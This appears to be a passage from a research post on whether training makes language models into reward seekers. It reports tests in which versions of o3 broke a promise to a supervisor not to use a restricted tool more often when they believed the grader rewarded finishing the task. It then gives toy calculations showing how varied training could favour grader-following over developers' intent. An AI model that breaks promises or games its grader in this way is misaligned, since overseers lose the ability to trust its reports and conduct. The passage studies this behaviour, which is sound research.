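In a further test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on these experiments, reports how often the model broke its promise.

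| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described developers who wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would score well.

These percentages can be treated like the choices of a soft-optimal person. Suppose the model gives weight G to the grader's wishes and D to the developers', and has a fixed leaning towards or away from breaking promises. With β at 1, half the difference between the two log-odds equals G − D, which is about 0.4 for the early version and 2.1 for the late one. The percentages don't determine G and D separately. For the late version, the table fits a model with G at 2.1 and D at 0, which gives no weight to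 its developers' wishes, as well as it fits one with G at 5.1 and D at 3, which gives them considerable weight.

Comparing each party with one that hardly influences the model's behavior would separate these cases. The coding tests included a fictional EU regulation for roughly this purpose. The tests also help to rule out another explanation, that later versions simply learned the documents better. Better learning should also have widened the gaps between users, developers and the regulation, but those gaps stayed small while the grader gap tended to rise.

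The trend may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it and did not find the effect. The project used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.)

### Why varied training may not help

Moving the cheese around doesn't expose a mouse that simply wants reward, and varied training could even encourage that goal.

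The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives, its log-odds rise in proportion to its advantage, just as a useful gene spreads. With one constant fitted to a single training run, a version of the equation predicted the gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. Measurements taken before training also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would spread or die out. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They argue that researchers can use such measurements to test arguments about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

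A simplified calculation shows why variety in the training tasks could matter. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick that earns full reward, like going to the corner, while grader-following, which means working out what the grader wants and doing it, earns full reward on every kind. Before training, the trick is a million times as common as grader-following in each kind of task. Training can raise the log-odds of a strategy that always works by 20 in total, and training time is split equally between the kinds of task. With ten kinds, grader-following gains the full 20, but each trick gains only 2 because it earns reward in only a tenth of the training.

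| Kinds of task | Odds of grader-following against the local trick after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 45 |
| 4 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 66 to 1 |

This ignores the fact that a strategy's advantage shrinks once most attempts succeed, so the real effect would be weaker.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, no matter how rare it is at the start.

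But trying to do what the developers intend also works in every kind of task as long as the grader is right, so variety should favour it over narrow tricks just as strongly. The grader's mistakes favour grader-following over the intended goal. If the grader rewards the wrong behaviour in 1% of tasks, the calculation above gives grader-following an extra 0.2 in log-odds, which multiplies its odds relative to the intended goal by only 1.2. With fifty times as much training, the factor is about 22,000.
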